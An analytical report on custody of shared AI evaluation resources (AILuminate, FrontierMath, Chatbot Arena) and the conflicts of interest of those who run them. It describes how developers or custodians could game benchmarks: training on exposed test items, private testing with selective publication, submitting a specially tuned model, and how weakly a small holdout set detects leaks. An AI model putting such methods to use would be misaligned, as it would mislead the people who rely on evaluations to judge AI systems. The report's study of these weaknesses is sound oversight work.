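# Who holds shared AI safety infrastructure, and the conflicts of interest of those who run it

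## What shared safety infrastructure is and how its holder can profit from it

Shared AI safety infrastructure consists of the common resources that AI companies, researchers and governments rely on to judge whether AI systems are safe. It includes test sets, public leaderboards, testing software, safety data, pooled research money and arrangements that give outsiders access to unreleased models. The holder of a resource often does business with the companies whose systems the resource is used to measure.

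MLCommons, an industry nonprofit, runs one such resource, AILuminate, which tests how chatbots respond to people who ask for dangerous, illegal or otherwise undesirable help. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes 24,000 prompts spread evenly over twelve categories of hazard. Developers can request half of the prompts for practice. MLCommons keeps the other half secret and uses it to grade systems on a scale from Poor to Excellent. It also keeps secret which language models evaluate the answers and how it combines their judgments, because a developer with a copy of the evaluator could use it to filter its own chatbot's answers and get a perfect score for a product that isn't perfectly safe.

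Developers, firms that build products on their models, and the standards bodies and policymakers who write the rules are all meant to rely on the grades. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) adds journalists, who report AI progress largely through test scores.

Many people could also profit from what MLCommons holds. A developer that saw the secret prompts early could tune its model to them. The three suppliers that wrote the prompts could sell them to someone else as well, though their contracts forbid it. Employees of Google, Meta and NVIDIA co-wrote the paper, and one of the effort's three chairs works at Google. The first published results covered Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI, and companies that sponsored the work could choose to have their systems included. MLCommons (2026) has since announced a programme, backed by Google, Microsoft, KPMG and Qualcomm, that will offer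 developers private tests as a service and give buyers a simple risk label. None of this is evidence that anyone has misused the secret prompts. MLCommons uses several models to mark responses, partly so that no developer's own model can favour that developer's products, and it threatens permanent bans for breaking its rules.

MLCommons is a custodian, meaning a person or body that holds and runs a shared resource on which others depend. A conflict of interest is a private interest that could sway someone's judgement in a duty owed to others, whether or not it does. Self-dealing is using a position of trust to benefit oneself or one's owner. A custodian can have a conflict of interest for years without self-dealing, so a critic who has shown the conflict has not yet shown self-dealing.

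### Why a hidden test is hard to check

Custodians have good reason to keep test items secret. Developers train language models on much of the public web, and a model that has seen the questions in training can score well from memory. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers wrote new school mathematics problems to match a well-known public set. The accuracy of some models fell by up to 13% on the new problems. Using a secret set of items, called a holdout set, removes most of the advantage of having seen the questions.

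Keeping a test's questions private keeps out cheats, but it also stops outsiders from checking whether the questions are fair, why a score moved, or who has already seen them. Cruz and Aji write that closed tests "trade away community auditability". *IBIB* (2026), a private test of business AI systems, is unusually frank about this. It was written entirely by employees of Iterate.ai, which sells such systems, and an employee of the firm held the role of accountable operator. The paper discloses the conflict, concedes that a private set of questions is "unfalsifiable by the reader", and says its own elaborate controls are not a sufficient answer.

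The test prompts are also not hidden equally from everyone. To test a model that runs only on its developer's servers, the custodian has to send the hidden prompts to those servers. Ghosh and colleagues list this among the known ways a test like theirs can fail. A large developer whose models are tested may therefore receive prompts that an outside academic will never see.

### What a custodian can do with its position

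There are at least six ways to turn custody to private advantage.

- Giving some parties better access: a custodian lets one developer practise on items that its rivals have never seen.
- Using the data oneself: a custodian that also builds models, or whose owner does, trains on the test, which is the worry behind OpenAI's ownership of questions in FrontierMath, a mathematics test on which OpenAI's own models compete.
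- Choosing which results appear: a custodian publishes a client's good score and leaves the bad one in a drawer.
- Changing the rules or terms: Amazon controls the interface that rival storage systems copy in order to call themselves "S3-compatible", so Amazon can change what the claim means.
- Selling the resource: the owner of a testing tool that several AI companies use sells it to one of them.
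- Withdrawing it: a widely used test of toxic language depends for its scoring on Perspective API, an online service that Branford and Kraft describe as soon to be terminated.

The Amazon case comes from *The Substitution Escrow Threshold* (2026), a paper about software compatibility whose argument also applies to safety tests. A claim of compatibility is weak if the vendor it is meant to constrain controls the definition, the tests and the process for changing them. The paper's remedy is a process that several interested parties control and that could continue if the dominant vendor changed direction. This does not require a perfectly neutral custodian.

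Choosing what counts needs a closer look, because it can leave no false number behind. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, as a weighted collection of items. Suppose a company spends effort ℓ on influencing the design. The weight of item j then becomes

ω_j = ω_j⁰ + λ · ℓ · a_j

where ω_j⁰ is the weight the item would have had anyway, a_j records whether the item suits that company's strengths, and λ is how open the design process is to influence. The return on such effort rises with λ and with the rewards that a high score brings. If the only possible weights are "in" and "out", the same equation describes the selection of items. Nobody has to alter a score. It is enough to decide which abilities go into the test and when an awkward item should retire.

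Honest custodians also have to retire items and replace them as they go stale. In the same model, an item separates strong systems from weak ones only while its difficulty is close to what the best systems can do and developers have not seen it. An outsider cannot easily tell whether a custodian retired an item because it was stale or because it was embarrassing.

### When misuse pays

The incentive fits in one line. For a custodian that cares only about money, misuse pays when

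G > p × L

where G is the gain from misuse, p is the chance that someone detects it, and L is what the custodian then loses in customers, reputation and penalties. The figures in the table are invented, and round, to show how the parts move.

| Situation (invented figures) | Gain | Chance of detection | Loss if caught | Expected loss | Does misuse pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open test, owner staying | $2m | 50% | $20m | $10m | No |
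| Hidden test, owner staying | $2m | 5% | $20m | $1m | Yes |
| Hidden test with an outside audit, owner staying | $2m | 20% | $20m | $4m | No |
| Hidden test with an outside audit, owner about to sell | $2m | 20% | $5m | $1m | Yes |

The open test and the hidden one differ only in the chance of detection, and that difference is enough to make misuse profitable. An outside audit restores the deterrent. If the owner then decides to sell, most of the damage from a later scandal will fall on the buyer, so the owner's own loss shrinks from $20m to $5m and the audit no longer deters misuse. The chance of detection must now exceed 40% to keep the owner honest, compared with 10% for an owner who stays. A sale can also increase the gain from misuse if flattering results raise the sale price.

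A careful buyer can, however, demand warranties or hold back part of the price, which puts the loss back on the seller. A custodian may also argue, with some justification, that its business depends entirely on trust. If a scandal would destroy a business worth $200m, even a 5% chance of detection means an expected loss of $10m, which outweighs a gain of $2m. This argument is strongest for a custodian with no other business and weaker for a company that runs the test as a sideline. The inequality shows who has a reason to cheat, but it leaves out conscience, which is probably a large part of why most people with such a reason don't cheat.

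Custodians also need funding. Esposito and Zhang argue that a good test resembles a public good because regulators, buyers and rival researchers all benefit from it, while its producer captures only a fraction of the value and so invests too little. (Their wage data on expert question-writers come from micro1, a firm that supplies such experts, but this argument does not depend on the data.) The companies being tested are the obvious funders, since they have the money and care about the scores.

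### The trustee's rule

An English court faced this problem in *Keech v Sandford* (1726), where a trustee held the lease of a market for a child. When the lease was about to expire, the trustee asked the landlord to renew it for the child's benefit. The landlord refused because the lease covered only the market's profits, which left nothing to seize if the rent went unpaid, and because a child could not bind himself by a promise. The trustee then took the lease in his own name. The landlord's refusal was genuine, so the child lost nothing he could have had.

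The Lord Chancellor still made the trustee hand over the lease and the profits. "I do not say there is a fraud in this case," he remarked, and he admitted that it might seem hard for the trustee to be the only person who could not have the lease. But he reasoned that if trustees could take a lease whenever a landlord refused to renew, few leases would be renewed for the beneficiaries. A court usually cannot tell how hard a trustee tried to renew, so the rule prevents trustees from profiting by not trying.

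The rule still stands. Seven justices of the UK Supreme Court heard an appeal about it in *Rukhadze v Recovery Partners* (2025). The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) reports that the court refused to let fiduciaries, people who owe another this loyalty, keep a profit by showing that they would have made it anyway. They must account for every profit that comes from their position unless the person they serve gave fully informed consent. A companion rule bars them from putting themselves where their interest and duty conflict without such consent. If the rule applied to the custodian of a hidden test, a custodian that had used the questions for its own model could not defend itself by arguing that the model would have scored just as well without them.

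Most custodians, however, are not trustees. LawTeacher, a legal education site, explains in its account of the same case that the duty is part of an undertaking of single-minded loyalty to someone. Neither a contract to host a test nor a mission statement about serving humanity is by itself such an undertaking. A contractor owes what the contract specifies. It is also unclear to whom a test's custodian would owe loyalty, since the developers who take the test, the buyers who read the results and the public want different things from it. The trustee's rule is therefore a standard for judging custodians, and only occasionally grounds for a legal claim.

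### Separation, disclosure and oversight

Where the law does not impose the duty, three safeguards can stand in for part of it.

Structural separation puts two conflicting functions in different organisations, or separates them with a barrier that staff and data may not cross. This lowers the gain in the inequality above, because the people who hold the test no longer profit from its results. Cruz and Aji propose dividing the work of a sealed exam among four groups, so that one sets the rules, one chooses the tasks, one runs the models, one writes the report, and none controls the whole exam. People who write tasks could not enter a model in the same round. The equivalent for individuals is recusal, which means standing aside from a decision because of a conflict of interest. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends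 recusal for any evaluator who holds shares in the company being evaluated, or whose immediate family does. It also borrows a rule from American financial auditing that an organisation should not sell advice to a company it checks.

Disclosure makes detection more likely, and it need not reveal the questions. Esposito and Zhang distinguish publishing a test's items from publishing its procedures. Publishing live items makes a test lose its value sooner, because developers train on them. A custodian can be held accountable without exposing the items if it publishes who governs the test, how it chooses experts, how it checks for leaks and when it retires items. Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping the items secret and publishing everything else. The advice is sensible, but they assume the direction of these effects in their model and do not measure them. Disclosure also has limits, since readers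 of *IBIB* know about the conflict of interest but still cannot check the questions.

Oversight means that someone outside the custodian can inspect what it did and hold it to account. This raises the chance of detecting misconduct and, where the overseer can impose penalties, increases what the custodian loses if caught. Some oversight takes little effort. Cruz and Aji propose that the custodian publish a hash of the sealed questions before the exam and release all the questions afterwards. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it no longer matches if anyone edits the file. It would therefore reveal whether anyone had swapped the questions, but not whether anyone had read them early. To check that, an overseer needs access logs and the right to demand them. Nobody has yet run the proposed exam, and Cruz and Aji grant that it would still need organisers whom people trust.

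### Who designs a test and who can run it

Custody of a test involves more than holding its questions and answers. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) splits control over an evaluation into two powers. Design authority is the power to decide what a test covers, which harms count and how to score them. Infrastructure authority is the power over the computers, data, money and model access that the test needs. An evaluator can have a lot of one and none of the other.

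Adan and colleagues applied the distinction to twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. In three of these, African researchers designed a benchmark but ran it on computing credits or model access that outside providers could withdraw. Adan and colleagues rated their independence as partial. They gave the same rating to Lelapa AI in South Africa, which designed its own work but ran it on free credits from Microsoft. Only two projects rated high, and both controlled their own resources as well as their design: Sunbird AI in Uganda, which works on speech recognition, and SAfriSenti, a South African university project on the sentiment of social media posts. In four projects, outsiders held the infrastructure and all or part of the design, and Africans mostly supplied data, labelling or tasks. The remaining two projects reviewed documents and ran no models.

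That result is less striking than it sounds, because the definition of independence already includes the ability to run and repeat tests. The paper acknowledges that this makes some of the link true by definition. The result also depends on the coding, which counts a charitable grant as the evaluator's own resource but not a company's credits. This accounts for much of the difference between Sunbird and Lelapa, although a grant also runs out.

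The second half of the study covers three joint tests that an international network of government AI institutes published in 2024 and 2025. The same split appears there, and in every test the institutes that led also ran the models. A shortage of money is harder to accept as the explanation here, because most of the ten member institutes belong to rich countries. Canada, for example, is not short of computers but has no recorded model run in any of the three tests.

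Neither has Kenya, the network's only African member. In the February 2025 exercise, its institute labelled and analysed answers in Kiswahili. In the July 2025 exercise, on AI agents, it wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, along with the tools to go with them. Singapore's institute then ran those tasks on its own platform and scored them by its own methods. Four institutes outside the leadership contributed substantially to the design of that exercise, and only Kenya's has no recorded run. The automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers between 15% and 41% of the time, depending on the scoring model. Kiswahili was among the three languages where they did worst, and the people best placed to notice the errors had no authority over the scorer.

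Adan and colleagues do not claim that this division of labour caused the errors or that anyone forced it on Kenya, and they do not accuse Singapore of seeking private gain. The records cannot show whether Kenya's role was chosen or constrained, and a run missing from a report may still have taken place. Running every task on one platform is a reasonable way to get comparable results. But control can be badly unequal even when everybody behaves well. Branford and Kraft similarly argue that, with benchmarks generally, harm can build up from practices that are each defensible, even when nobody does wrong.

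### Three grades of evidence

Complaints against custodians often slide from "they could have" to "they did", so it matters what kind of evidence supports them.

The weakest claim is that an arrangement permits misuse, and contracts, ownership records and access lists are enough to establish it. For example, AILuminate's sponsors had a say in whether their systems appeared in the first results, but this arrangement implies nothing about anyone's conduct.

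Measured unequal treatment, where a count shows that one party got more attempts, more data, earlier access or better terms than another, is stronger evidence. The count doesn't show the reason, which could be favouritism, a published policy that some parties used more than others, or convenience. The joint-testing records belong near this grade, though they count roles in a shared project, not favours.

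Proving deliberate misuse also requires evidence of intent, such as an internal message, an admission, or a finding by a court or an investigator with access to the files. Such evidence is scarce when tests are hidden, so its absence is only weak evidence of innocence. The court in *Keech v Sandford* took the lease away because of the arrangement alone, without requiring proof of intent. That is a fair way to decide who may hold a resource, but it does little to establish who has cheated.

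## FrontierMath, a mathematics test owned by one of the companies it measures

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that researches trends in AI, built it with more than 60 mathematicians and runs the tests. OpenAI, whose own models are tested on the problems, paid for the work and owns them.

FrontierMath's first 300 problems make up Tiers 1 to 3, and a later set of 50 harder ones makes up Tier 4. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* estimates that a typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take several days. A model answers a problem by submitting a short Python program that returns a definite result, often a whole number, which Epoch's software compares with a stored answer.

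The test measures ability, not safety, but some of the people who wrote problems for it were concerned about safety. A commenter on *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* argued that some of them would not have wanted to contribute if they had known OpenAI would have exclusive access.

### How the funding came out

According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch built a pilot with money from the technology investor Nat Friedman, then approached several possible funders and settled on OpenAI, which commissioned the 300 problems. Scientific American reports that in September 2024 Epoch hired Elliot Glazer, a recent mathematics PhD, to work on the project. In November Epoch published the paper that introduced the test, without mentioning OpenAI. Epoch had asked OpenAI for permission to name the company but did not yet have it.

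On 20 December 2024 OpenAI unveiled o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and advertised a FrontierMath score of 25.2%, compared with a previous best of 2%. On the same day, with OpenAI's permission, Epoch added a line to the paper thanking OpenAI for its support, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch still did not disclose that OpenAI owned the problems or had most of the answers.

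An Epoch contractor then complained on the forum LessWrong that Epoch had withheld information from the contributing mathematicians. Fortune (2025) reports that Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. Epoch set out the terms of ownership and access later in January 2025, about a month after the o3 score made headlines.

### What OpenAI held and what Epoch could do

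OpenAI owned all 300 commissioned problems. It had all the problem statements and all the solutions except those to 50 problems, which Epoch would withhold. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions or answers with anyone else, and OpenAI's permission to name it publicly as the sponsor. Few readers of the November paper could have guessed that a client had commissioned the test, though Epoch correctly points out that clients usually own what they commission.

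The 50-problem holdout set was also unfinished, so nobody could have used it to check the December score. Besiroglu had written about the set as if it existed, but Glazer wrote that Epoch was still developing it, and Epoch confirmed this in its January account.

Epoch later withheld a few more solutions, and for part of Tier 4 it withheld the questions too. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* shows how the private problems were divided before a June 2026 revision. Another twelve problems were public.

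| Private problems | Number | OpenAI had the questions | OpenAI had the solutions | Other AI companies had access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3, exposed | 237 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tiers 1–3, solutions withheld | 53 | Yes | No | No |
| Tier 4, exposed | 28 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tier 4, withheld entirely | 20 | No | No | No |

OpenAI also promised not to train its models on the problems. Besiroglu described this promise, the main limit on OpenAI, as a verbal agreement, although Epoch's own duties of secrecy were in a contract. A written clause would have been easier to enforce, but only withholding the problems would have stopped an engineer from copying them into a training set. Epoch had no obvious way to find out if that happened.

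The promise covered only training. A developer can also benefit from a test by running it on each experimental version of a model and keeping the changes that raise the score. Critics in the same LessWrong discussion thought this was the more likely benefit. With its own copy, OpenAI could test its models whenever it liked, whereas it would have got one score per model if Epoch alone had held the test and applied it only to new releases.

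### What the mathematicians knew

The contributors had signed confidentiality agreements that covered the problems but not the funding. To prevent leaks, Epoch told them not to email the problems or type them into shared online editors. The Decoder, relying on the contractor's post, reported that most contributors believed only Epoch would use their work.

Carina Hong, then a doctoral student in mathematics at Stanford, said that six mathematicians who had contributed significantly to FrontierMath told her they hadn't known OpenAI would have exclusive access. Most of them, she said, were not sure they would have taken part had they known (TechCrunch, *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI*, 2025). The six were a small share of the more than 60 contributors, and Hong did not say how she had found them, but nobody at Epoch disputed the substance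 of her account.

Besiroglu wrote in January 2025 that Epoch had told some contributors that an AI lab was providing funding, without naming the lab. *What is Epoch?* (2025), by Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, says that Epoch disclosed the OpenAI funding only to contributors who explicitly asked. The two accounts differ slightly on whether any contributors were told OpenAI's name. Either way, Epoch did not reliably inform contributors who didn't ask.

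The contract only partly explains this silence. Epoch has said the agreement allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. It could have told all 60 contributors this at the start, and those who objected could have left. Epoch accepted the blame for not doing so, and Besiroglu added that it should have negotiated harder for the right to be open.

### Whether OpenAI used the problems

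Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 "at all". This goes further than the promise not to train on the data. It is plausible because contributors were still writing problems in the autumn of 2024 and OpenAI announced o3 in December, which left little time to build a model around those problems.

McAleese and Besiroglu also argued that a lab benefits from keeping a test out of its training data. A developer that trains on a test can no longer use it to tell whether its next model is better, and hard tests that no model has seen are scarce. Glazer thought the score was genuine and that OpenAI had no incentive to lie about its internal results, but he said Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had run its own evaluation.

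The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, thought this naive. He argued that a scientist caught lying loses his career, but a technology company in a winner-take-all market needs a lie to last only until its lead is unbeatable, because by then its customers have nowhere else to go. In the inequality G > p × L, Romer is claiming that L, the loss if caught, is close to zero for such a company.

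Romer's argument depends on there being one winner, but so far there are several strong competitors, and by June 2026 a model from Anthropic led the FrontierMath rankings. He also predicted that OpenAI would never let Glazer assess o3 independently, but within three months Epoch had published its own, much lower score for the version OpenAI released. The argument about clean tests is incomplete too, because it covers only the reason OpenAI's researchers have to protect the test. The company also used the score in its marketing, where a higher number is better.

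The arrangement certainly made misuse possible and gave OpenAI access its competitors lacked. Nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. Sevilla conceded that the exclusive access had "diminished confidence" in results for OpenAI's models, and this loss of confidence harms OpenAI too if it behaved honestly.

### Why o3 later scored 10%

OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025. Epoch published its own results on 18 April (Crouse 2025, *OpenAI's o3*), and the model scored about 10%. On a test of a few hundred problems, luck cannot plausibly explain a fall from 25% to 10%.

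Several ordinary differences can explain the gap between OpenAI's score for o3 and the independent result. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*, reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, attributed the higher figure to "aggressive" computing settings, meaning that the model had far more computing time than a customer would pay for. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI’s o3 model scores lower than initially promised* reports that, according to Wenda Zhou of OpenAI, the company had also tuned the released version for speed, cost and everyday usefulness. Epoch also used an updated set of problems.

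Epoch's scores for a smaller model, o3-mini, had also differed from OpenAI's. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes a comment in which Epoch offered similar explanations and added, "We lack full insight into their methods."

The April result therefore does not show that the December score was false, because Epoch tested the product and OpenAI had tested a more expensive version that outsiders could not buy. OpenAI owned the problems, ran the test, chose the settings and announced the result, so nobody else could repeat the December measurement. Chen mentioned the settings at the time, but most people who repeated the "25%" figure left them out.

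### How much the withheld problems can reveal

The holdout set is the only safeguard that does not depend on trusting OpenAI. If OpenAI had trained a model on the solutions it holds, that model should score higher on those problems than on the withheld ones. Some gap will appear by chance, so the check works only if training on the solutions would produce a larger one.

Take the original plan of 250 exposed problems and 50 withheld, and a model whose true success rate p is 25% on both. The standard error of the difference between its two scores, which is roughly the size of gap that luck alone tends to produce, is

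SE = √[p(1 − p) × (1/250 + 1/50)] = √(0.1875 × 0.024) ≈ 0.067

or 6.7 percentage points. By the usual convention, a gap counts as evidence only when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, here about 13 points. A model could score 30% on the exposed problems and 18% on the withheld ones without failing the check.

That is a weak test for a model that scores about 25%, since 13 points is about half its score. Even a leak that added 13 points would go unnoticed about half the time. A leak would have to add about 19 points to be caught four times out of five.

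Most of the uncertainty comes from the smaller set. Withholding half of the 300 problems would have lowered the threshold only from 13 points to about 10. The holdout could have exposed a crude fraud, such as a model that had memorised the answers, but could not have ruled out a modest advantage.

Epoch AI has since published the comparison for several models. Its *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* gives the figures for GPT-5.2 Pro, and its post on GPT-5.4 gives the others. The last column uses Fisher's exact test, which suits small numbers, to show how often a gap at least as unlikely would arise if the two sets were equally hard and nothing had leaked.

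| Model and tiers | Exposed problems solved | Withheld problems solved | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 | About 3% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 | About 7% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 | About 20% |

On Tiers 1 to 3, the gap is in the direction a leak would produce, but chance could easily explain 10 points, since the threshold for a model scoring 50% is about 15. On Tier 4, both models did far better on problems OpenAI had never received. Epoch's conclusion that GPT-5.2 Pro showed "no evidence of over-fitting" is fair.

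The Tier 4 figures do raise doubt about whether the exposed and withheld problems are equally hard, as the comparison assumes. If they were, a gap as lopsided as GPT-5.2 Pro's would be rare. The withheld problems may be easier, or more of the exposed ones may have had faulty answers. Either difference could mask a moderate leak. An inexpensive remedy is to run a competitor's model on both sets. Its developer has seen neither, so the gap in its scores would show how much the sets differ in difficulty.

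Romer had a more basic objection to the holdout. OpenAI had the questions for the original 50 problems and lacked only the solutions. Romer argued that OpenAI could pay mathematicians to solve them, just as Epoch could. A company that did this would score equally well on both sets and pass the check. His objection still applies to the 53 held-out problems in Tiers 1 to 3, but not to the 20 in Tier 4, where Epoch also withholds the questions. With so few problems, though, the two scores must differ by nearly 30 points before the gap means much.

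Epoch does not keep even the Tier 4 questions entirely to itself. After technical trouble with its usual method, it ran GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website, which meant entering the questions into OpenAI's own service. Keeping the questions from the developer during testing would require a technical way to hide them.

### The errors found in 2026

On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human checking raised the total. The revised version, released on 12 June, corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together make up 42% of the original 350. The test now has 338 problems, 295 in Tiers 1 to 3 and 43 in Tier 4.

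Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical". Every model's score rose, but the rankings stayed similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored highest, with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4.

All the earlier scores, including o3's 25% and 10%, cannot be compared with scores on the revised version, because the original test could mark correct answers wrong. If a third of the stored answers were wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored about 67%. Epoch AI had earlier estimated, in *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models*, that the models of the time would level off below 70% even with all their attempts pooled. Errors in the stored answers may account for part of that limit.

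Very few people could have found the errors. Outside researchers could read twelve problems, and Epoch AI published full records of the models' attempts only for the ten public questions from the lower tiers. Contributors knew their own problems, and Epoch showed some contributors the models' solutions. Epoch's staff could see everything, and they found some faults. While testing GPT-5.2 Pro, they discovered that several OpenAI models had wrongly been denied credit on two problems, and they corrected the scores.

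OpenAI was the only other party that had most of the questions and solutions and a strong model whose answers it could check against them. It had good reason to report errors that lowered its models' scores and less reason to report errors that raised them. Its competitors could not report either kind. If only one company can dispute the answer key, the corrections may come to favour that company even if each of them is right.

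There is no sign that this happened. The rankings barely moved in June, and a competitor's model finished first. But Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists OpenAI as its partner in a 2026 "FrontierMath Data Audit", without an amount or terms. The owner of the test therefore seems to have had some part in repairing it. The errors remained for about nineteen months after the first paper. If the test had been public, other developers and academics would very probably have found many of them sooner, though models would also have trained on the questions.

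### What Epoch discloses now

Epoch now states alongside the FrontierMath scores that OpenAI funded the test and "has exclusive access to a subset of the benchmark", and it links to a conflict of interest statement. In November 2024, Epoch gave readers none of this information.

Epoch's wider policy grew out of the dispute. In June 2025 it committed to owning its future benchmarks and giving AI companies equitable access to them, either by publishing them or by offering any company controlled access for a fee. It also planned to disclose each benchmark's funders to every contributor, and to name them publicly by the time the benchmark was released. These commitments did not change OpenAI's rights over FrontierMath, including Tier 4, which Epoch was still preparing at the time.

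Epoch has also committed to disclosing research sponsorship and data-access agreements with industry, and when choosing partners it considers whether it will keep full editorial independence. It names donors who give $70,000 or more and lists most of its commercial partners, though it may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000. The list includes OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. Having several such clients makes Epoch less dependent on any one of them, but it also means Epoch has done paid work for many of the companies it ranks. Epoch also discloses that it invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, reasoning that these will gain value in the futures where its work matters most. These investments are odd for an organisation whose reports can affect how investors see the industry, though they may be financially sound.

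Such disclosure lets readers discount a score, but it does not give competitors the questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping held-out test sets under strict access controls at institutions outside the leading AI companies, and names Epoch among the organisations already doing part of this work. FrontierMath was at an outside institution from the start, but that did little good while the contract gave one AI company the questions, most of the answers and a veto over who else could see them.

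The best models now get nearly full marks on the test. OpenAI advertised a score of 98% on Tier 4 in *GPT‑6 Astra*, its September 2026 announcement of the model. That same month, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a successor made up of 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Because the problems were unsolved when Epoch chose them, there was no answer key for a sponsor to buy or an author to get wrong. Epoch still decides which problems count and how much a model may spend on them. Few safety tests can use this design, because a proof checker can't determine whether a chatbot has given someone dangerous help.

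## Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that sells services to the companies it ranks

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare the answers of AI models and vote for the better one. Its public ranking is based on these votes, so it doesn't need an answer key, which could leak or contain errors. Researchers and students at the University of California, Berkeley, opened the site in May 2023, and within two years it had become the standard ranking of chatbots. The company that now runs it, called LMArena in 2025 and Arena today, makes its money by testing models for AI developers, including some it ranks.

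Arena mostly ranks models by what people like rather than by safety. But in October 2026 it added a ranking of how well AI agents follow instructions and tell the truth about their work, and buyers may well read this ranking as a safety grade.

### How votes become scores

A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer or declares a tie. The site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes count only if cast before the reveal.

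A plain tally of wins would flatter a model that met weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that estimates the strength of every model at once from the record of who beat whom. If model i has strength π_i, the chance that it beats model j is

P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

and the best estimates are the strengths that make the actual votes most probable. Arena reports them on a scale borrowed from chess, where a score R equals 400 × log₁₀ π plus a constant. In terms of scores, the same formula reads

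P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i)/400))

If one model has 1,300 points and another has 1,250, the exponent is −50/400, or −0.125. Ten to that power is about 0.75, so the higher-rated model's chance of winning is 1/1.75, or about 57%. With a lead of 100 points, its chance is 64%.

The method can use shared opponents to compare two models that were never matched against each other. It needs a chain of matches that connects all the models, and every match must test the same thing. It also assumes that nobody selected a score because it happened to be high.

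### Private testing

In November 2024, researchers at the AI company Cohere thought the site was showing one of their models to voters less often than other companies' models. When they asked the organisers, they learned that some developers were testing several unreleased model versions on the public leaderboard without publishing every score, a practice called private testing.

The inquiry grew into *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a study of about 2 million matches covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. The lead authors work for Cohere, whose models Arena ranks, so rules that helped smaller developers would help their employer. They disclose this, and their co-authors include researchers from Princeton, Stanford, MIT and elsewhere.

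Most of the records came from data the operators had published, which leaves out private matches. To find the private models, the team collected about 5,800 matches from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They found 10 private models from Google, none from academic labs, and 27 from Meta, all in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. Meta had another 16 in a separate ranking for models that read images.

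The method is approximate, since a model can be wrong about its maker, and the three months happened to include a big launch by Meta. Still, in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the operators left the count of 27 unchallenged. What they rejected was the charge of favouritism. Any company could test as many versions as it liked, they wrote, so long as the site had capacity, and large companies tested more because they built more. They added that Cohere had itself tested nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. (Singh and colleagues count four, all for their own experiments, but over a shorter period and without image models.)

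The operators also pointed to a public policy on unreleased models that dated from March 2024. This answers only part of the complaint, because the policy presumably did not state that every company may test several versions of a model. In the same reply, the operators promised to update the policy to say so explicitly, and LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* has said so since about the middle of 2025. A small developer could have read the earlier rules carefully without learning that it could enter 27 models.

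It is therefore well established that some labs used private testing more than others, but not that Chatbot Arena treated them unequally. Singh and colleagues infer from the pattern that only certain companies knew private testing was available. That is a reasonable guess, but academic labs could also have used it less because they seldom have a dozen unreleased chatbots to test.

### The Llama 4 Maverick submission

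The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that Meta tested the 27 private versions before its public model entered the ranking in second place. That model, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, was not the Maverick that Meta offered for download.

The software developer and blogger Willison (2025) reproduced an April 2025 statement in which the operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please human voters. They also said Meta's reading of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". They published more than 2,000 of the model's matches, added the downloadable version to the site and promised to revise their rules.

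The public could not get the product that had been ranked, which is a clearer fault than a lucky score. LMArena's policy dated 8 September 2025 has no rule that deals with this directly, but Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated 30 April 2026, includes one. A company that wants a score before general release must now confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical, release the model within two weeks and give Arena access to it for at least 30 days. If the two models differ, Arena removes the score until it can retest.

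As written, the confirmation covers only this early-release route. A company that tests a model anonymously and later releases it in the ordinary way signs nothing, although votes cast before the release count towards the model's first score.

### Why the best of several scores is too high

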